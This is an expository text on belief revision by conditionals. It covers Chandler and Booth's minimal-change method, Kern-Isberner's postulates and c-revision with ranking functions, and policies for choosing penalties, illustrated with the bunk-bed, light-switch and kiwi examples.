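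5. If the agent now learns B, the most plausible B-worlds are all A-worlds, so it still believes A, as Recalcitrance requires.

Nayak and colleagues accepted this conclusion in 1996 and identified revision by a conditional with lexicographic revision by its material counterpart. Anyone who thinks that Alice may change her mind about Bob when she hears that he lied cannot accept this. Using lexicographic revision for conditionals and another rule for facts does not help. "If ⊤, then B", where ⊤ is a tautology, amounts to B, so the agent would respond differently to the same news depending on its phrasing.

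### The smallest change that secures the conditional

Chandler and Booth instead start from the revision by A ⊃ B and correct it. Their method works with any rule for factual sentences:

1. Revise by A ⊃ B.
2. In the resulting order, find the most plausible worlds where A and B are both true. Collect every (A ⊃ B)-world that is at least as plausible as these.
3. Move the collected worlds above all the others, and leave the order otherwise unchanged.

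In the bunk-bed example with natural revision, step 2 collects every world except the one with Akira above Bashir, and step 3 moves that world to the bottom. This gives the last column of the table.

Chandler and Booth justify their method with a theorem about minimal change. They require the final order to accept A ⇒ B and to keep the (A ⊃ B)-worlds in the order that step 1 gave them. They measure the distance between two orders by adding 2 for each pair of worlds whose order is reversed and 1 for each pair that is tied in only one of the orders. Of the orders that meet both requirements, exactly one is closest to the result of step 1, and their method produces it.

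The second requirement matters in the bunk-bed example. The parent has learned nothing that bears on which bed the children would have shared, so the two same-bed worlds should stay equally plausible. For the parent to accept the conditional, "both on top" must become more plausible than the world with Akira above Bashir, and so must "both on the bottom".

Under this method, learning a conditional has the same effect on factual beliefs as learning A ⊃ B. If the agent already accepts the conditional after the first step, the later steps change nothing. When the first step uses natural, restrained or lexicographic revision, the A-worlds end up ordered as if the agent had ignored the ¬A-worlds and revised by B.

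The method makes only the change that acceptance requires, so an agent may hold the new conditional very weakly. Suppose the parent had thought "both on the bottom" less plausible than "both on top", with the two different-bed worlds still tied for first place. With natural or restrained revision in step 1, the final order is then:

1. Akira on the bottom, Bashir on top
2. both on top
3. Akira on top, Bashir on the bottom
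4. both on the bottom

If the parent next learns that Bashir slept on the bottom, the candidates are the last two worlds. The parent concludes that Akira slept above him, contrary to the conditional. This would be reasonable if the conditional was a guess, but not if it came from Bashir's own parent. Lexicographic revision in step 1 would swap the last two worlds, and the parent would conclude that both slept on the bottom. Revising by conditionals therefore involves the same choice between strong and weak acceptance that divides the rules for factual sentences.

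### Two earlier methods

Boutilier and Goldszmidt had extended natural revision to conditionals in 1993. If the agent does not yet accept A ⇒ B, their method has two steps:

1. Give up A ⇒ ¬B, by moving the most plausible worlds where A and B are both true to the level of the most plausible worlds where A is true and B false.
2. Add A ⇒ B, by moving the latter worlds to a new level just below.

Chandler and Booth object that an agent who believes A will always come to believe B on learning "if A, then B", so it can never conclude that A is false because B is false. In their example, someone believes that the bathroom light is on because the switch is down. The owner of the house says that if the light is on, the switch is up. The natural reaction is to keep believing that the switch is down and conclude that the light is off.

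Suppose the person initially ranks "on, down" first, "off, down" second, "on, up" third and "off, up" fourth. Step 1 moves "on, up" to the top, and step 2 puts "on, down" just below it. The person now believes the switch is up. Chandler and Booth's method instead puts "off, down" first.

The fault comes from the first step, which lifts "on, up" over "off, down" although the owner's remark gives no reason to do so. The same thing happens with the bunk beds, where "both on top" rises to share first place with "Akira on the bottom, Bashir on top", so the parent stops believing that the children slept in different beds. Because the method uses natural revision for factual sentences, it also makes the observer forget the colour of the red bird.

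Hansson proposed in 1992 that an agent should move to the closest belief states that accept the conditional and, if several are equally close, keep only the conditional beliefs they share. Chandler and Booth show that, if belief states are plausibility orders and the distance between two orders is the number of disagreements between them, this proposal also reduces to natural revision for factual sentences. It can also violate KM6, because there may be no single order whose conditional beliefs are exactly those that several orders share.

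### Kern-Isberner's postulates

Gabriele Kern-Isberner (2003), in *A thorough axiomatization of a principle of conditional preservation in belief revision*, sets out conditions on any rule for learning a conditional, as Darwiche and Pearl had done for factual sentences. She starts by dividing the worlds into three groups according to a conditional A ⇒ B. A world verifies the conditional if A and B are both true there, falsifies it if A is true and B is false, and is neutral if A is false.

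She defines two ways in which another conditional C ⇒ D can be related to A ⇒ B.

- C ⇒ D is perpendicular to A ⇒ B if all the C-worlds belong to a single one of the three groups. If the agent learns "if it is a bird, it flies", then "if it is a bird that flies, it sings" is perpendicular, because every flying bird verifies the new rule.
- C ⇒ D is a subconditional of A ⇒ B if every world that verifies C ⇒ D also verifies A ⇒ B, and every world that falsifies the first also falsifies the second. "If it is a red bird, it flies" is a subconditional of "if it is a bird, it flies".

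Three postulates then restrict what may happen when the agent learns A ⇒ B. Chandler and Booth give the matching conditions on the order.

| | Conditional beliefs | Plausibility order |
|---|---|---|
| CR5 | The agent neither gains nor loses a perpendicular conditional. | The order within each of the three groups stays the same. |
| CR6 | The agent keeps any subconditional C ⇒ D that it accepted. | A verifying world that was strictly more plausible than a falsifying world remains so. |
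| CR7 | If C ⇒ D is a subconditional, the agent does not come to accept C ⇒ ¬D. | A verifying world that was at least as plausible as a falsifying world remains so. |

The Darwiche–Pearl postulates are the special case in which A is a tautology. The agent then learns B, and no worlds are neutral. A conditional is perpendicular exactly when its antecedent implies B or implies ¬B, so CR5 becomes C1 and C2 together. The subconditionals are the conditionals equivalent to C ⇒ B for some C, so CR6 becomes C3 and CR7 becomes C4.

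Kern-Isberner's remaining postulates, CR0 to CR4, adapt basic AGM ideas and are uncontroversial except for CR2. Under CR2, learning a conditional that the agent already accepts changes nothing. When the antecedent A is a tautology, this implies that learning a fact the agent already believes never changes the order. CR2 therefore conflicts with Independence, under which repetition can break ties. Lexicographic, restrained and reinforcement revision all violate CR2. A defender of these rules can reject CR2 and keep CR5 to CR7, which do not depend on it.

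CR5 to CR7 do not restrict how neutral worlds move relative to the others. In an example from Chandler and Booth, someone visiting their home town expects to find neither of two old friends, Alex and Ben, there. They consider "only Alex" and "only Ben" equally plausible, and "both" the least plausible. They then hear that if Alex is in town, so is Ben. This should not make "only Alex" more plausible than "only Ben", but CR5 to CR7 allow it because "only Ben" is a neutral world and "only Alex" a falsifying one. Chandler and Booth's method rules this out whenever the rule for revising by factual sentences satisfies C1 to C4.

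### Conditional preservation and c-revision

Kern-Isberner uses ranking functions to state a single stronger requirement, the principle of conditional preservation. For revision by one conditional, it requires all worlds in the same group to change rank by the same amount. This extends the uniform shift in Spohn's update from two groups of worlds to three, and has the same justification.

A revision that obeys the principle and secures the conditional is a c-revision. Kern-Isberner, Hahn and colleagues, in *Strategic Principles for Revising Ranking Functions*, a workshop paper from November 2025, give the version for one conditional. The new rank of each world w is

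- κ(w) − κ(A ⊃ B) + η, if w falsifies A ⇒ B;
- κ(w) − κ(A ⊃ B), otherwise.

The number η is a penalty for falsifying the conditional, and the subtraction brings the lowest rank back to 0. For the agent to accept A ⇒ B, the best verifying world must end up with a lower rank than the best falsifying world. This gives the inequality

η > κ(A ∧ B) − κ(A ∧ ¬B).

In the bunk-bed example, the different-bed worlds have rank 0 and the same-bed worlds have rank 1. This makes κ(A ∧ B) = 1 and κ(A ∧ ¬B) = 0, so the penalty must be greater than 1. Since κ(A ⊃ B) is 0, nothing needs to be subtracted.

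| Akira | Bashir | Start | Penalty 1 (too small) | Penalty 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | Top | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top | Bottom | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Top | Top | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bottom | Bottom | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With penalty 1, the parent believes that Akira slept on the bottom and Bashir on top, but has no view about which bed Bashir slept in, supposing Akira slept on top. Penalty 2 makes the parent accept the conditional and produces the same order as Chandler and Booth's method.

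The formula is the one for reinforcement revision by A ⊃ B, with the penalty η in place of the strength of the evidence. Revising by the conditional therefore differs only in that it can require a larger penalty. To believe A ⊃ B, the agent needs η to exceed κ(A ⊃ B) − κ(A ∧ ¬B). To accept the conditional, the agent needs η to exceed κ(A ∧ B) − κ(A ∧ ¬B), which is at least as large because κ(A ⊃ B) is never greater than κ(A ∧ B).

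Ranks also let the agent choose how firmly to accept the conditional, by setting the size of the penalty. In the variant where "both on the bottom" is less plausible than "both on top", suppose "both on the bottom" has rank 2 instead of 1. If the parent then learns that Bashir slept on the bottom, a penalty of 2 makes it equally plausible that Akira slept on the top or the bottom. With a penalty of 3, the parent concludes that both slept on the bottom.

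The principle also applies to probabilities. Kern-Isberner shows that minimising cross-entropy, which adopts the probabilities closest to the old ones by an information-theoretic measure, is an instance of it. Van Fraassen raised a well-known difficulty for this method in 1981. A soldier, Judy Benjamin, is lost and thinks she is equally likely to be in Blue or Red territory and, if in Red, equally likely to be in either of two areas. She then hears by radio that if she is in Red territory, the odds are three to one that she is in the first area. This seems irrelevant to which territory she is in, but minimising cross-entropy raises the probability of Blue from 50% to about 53%.

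C-revision on ranks avoids this result. If all the possibilities have rank 0 and Judy learns "if Red, then the first area", c-revision penalizes the second area. Red stays at rank 0 because a sentence has the rank of its most plausible world. The parent in the bunk-bed example does come to disbelieve the antecedent, but only because the conditional excluded the sole rank-0 world with Akira on top.

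### Learning several conditionals at once

An agent can also learn a set of conditionals at once. Kern-Isberner's c-revisions can give each conditional its own penalty and raise a world's rank by the sum of the penalties for the conditionals it falsifies. Each penalty must be large enough for the agent to accept its conditional once all the penalties are applied. This gives one inequality per conditional, and the inequalities have to be solved together. If all ranks are finite, every consistent set has a solution, and usually more than one.

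The general principle of conditional preservation compares groups of worlds instead of pairs. Suppose an agent learns "if it has wings, it flies" and "if it has feathers, it flies". A flying animal with both features verifies both rules, and one with neither feature verifies neither rule. A flying animal with only wings verifies the first rule, and one with only feathers verifies the second. The first two animals together verify each rule once and falsify neither, as do the last two, so the principle requires the total change in rank to be the same for both groups.

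Revising by a set of sentences can solve the circuit problem. Suppose an agent with no opinions learns "the adder works" and "the multiplier works" as two separate items, each with penalty 1. The case where both work stays at rank 0, the two cases where only one works move to rank 1, and the case where neither works moves to rank 2. If the agent then learns that the adder is not working, it still believes that the multiplier works, as it can under Delgrande and Jin's parallel revision. Kern-Isberner also defends C2 by distinguishing a set of sentences from their conjunction, because in her view a conjunction suggests that its parts are connected.

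Her main example concerns birds. An agent with no opinions learns five rules together: birds fly, penguins are birds, penguins do not fly, birds have wings, and kiwis are birds. It gives a penalty of 2 to each rule about penguins and 1 to each of the others. No rule mentions the wings of kiwis, but the agent concludes that kiwis have wings because they are birds. It then learns that they do not. The best winged kiwi has rank 0 and the best wingless one has rank 1, so the penalty for a winged kiwi must be at least 2.

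| Best world with a kiwi that is | Before | After "kiwis have no wings" | Before, if "kiwis are birds" is firmer | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A winged bird | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| A wingless bird | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A winged non-bird | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| A wingless non-bird | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

In the third column, the agent no longer accepts that kiwis are birds. It held this rule no more firmly than the rule that birds have wings, and a wingless kiwi must break one of the two. Kern-Isberner finds this doubt reasonable but notes that someone may be surer that kiwis are birds. In the last two columns, the rule that kiwis are birds has a penalty of 2 instead of 1, and the agent keeps it.

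The result also depends on whether the agent learns the rules together or one after another. Kern-Isberner considers an agent who first learns the four rules other than "penguins do not fly", each with penalty 1, and then learns that rule with penalty 2. A flightless penguin that is a bird breaks "birds fly", and one that is not a bird breaks "penguins are birds". Both have a total penalty of 1, so the agent has no view about whether penguins are birds. An agent that learns all five rules together gives "penguins are birds" a penalty of 2, so it still accepts that rule. Kern-Isberner recommends revising by all the rules together if they concern the same situation, and one after another if they do not.

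Revision by conditionals also gives a meaning to conditionals whose antecedents are themselves conditionals, which Levi and Gärdenfors had disputed. Kern-Isberner extends the Ramsey test so that an agent accepts (A ⇒ B) ⇒ (C ⇒ D) exactly when it would accept C ⇒ D after revising by A ⇒ B. The agent can apply this test even if it currently accepts A ⇒ ¬B. Goldszmidt and Pearl had proposed adding A ⇒ B to the agent's stock of rules and working out the consequences afresh, but that fails in this case because the two rules contradict each other. Levi's doubt that any way of coming to accept a conditional is uniquely right still applies, since different penalties may lead to different answers.

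### Choosing the penalty

The inequalities set only a minimum for each penalty, so an agent needs a policy for choosing the exact value. Sezgin's 2023 dissertation also uses conditional preservation as the framework for revising by sets of conditionals. Kern-Isberner and colleagues examine how penalties in different revisions should relate to each other when each revision is by a single factual sentence or a single conditional.

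They first adapt the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that singled out natural, restrained and lexicographic revision, so that it applies to differences in rank. For c-revisions by factual sentences, if the principle covers all revisions of one ranking function, every sentence must carry the same penalty, which must exceed the highest rank of any world. This gives a form of lexicographic revision. If the principle also covers revisions of different ranking functions, the penalty must be infinite, so the agent could never again regard a world where the new sentence is false as possible. They report that the same holds for conditionals.

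They therefore propose that the penalty should exceed its minimum by a fixed amount c, the same for every ranking function and every conditional:

η = κ(A ∧ B) − κ(A ∧ ¬B) + c, where c is at least 1.

In the bunk-bed example, c = 1 gives the penalty of 2. They prove that a c-revision follows this policy if and only if it satisfies a new postulate, which compares the effects of different conditionals on different ranking functions.

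Under this policy, an agent that learns something always ends up accepting it with firmness c, however firmly it accepted it before. If the agent already accepted A ⇒ B with a firmness greater than c, the formula gives a negative penalty, and hearing the conditional again would weaken the agent's acceptance of it. Spohn's update has the same effect on factual beliefs when the new firmness is lower than the old. Kern-Isberner and colleagues define penalties as non-negative, so no finite c can satisfy their formula in such cases. To let repetition strengthen a conditional, the agent could instead add a fixed penalty to the falsifying worlds whenever it already accepts the conditional, as reinforcement revision does for factual sentences.
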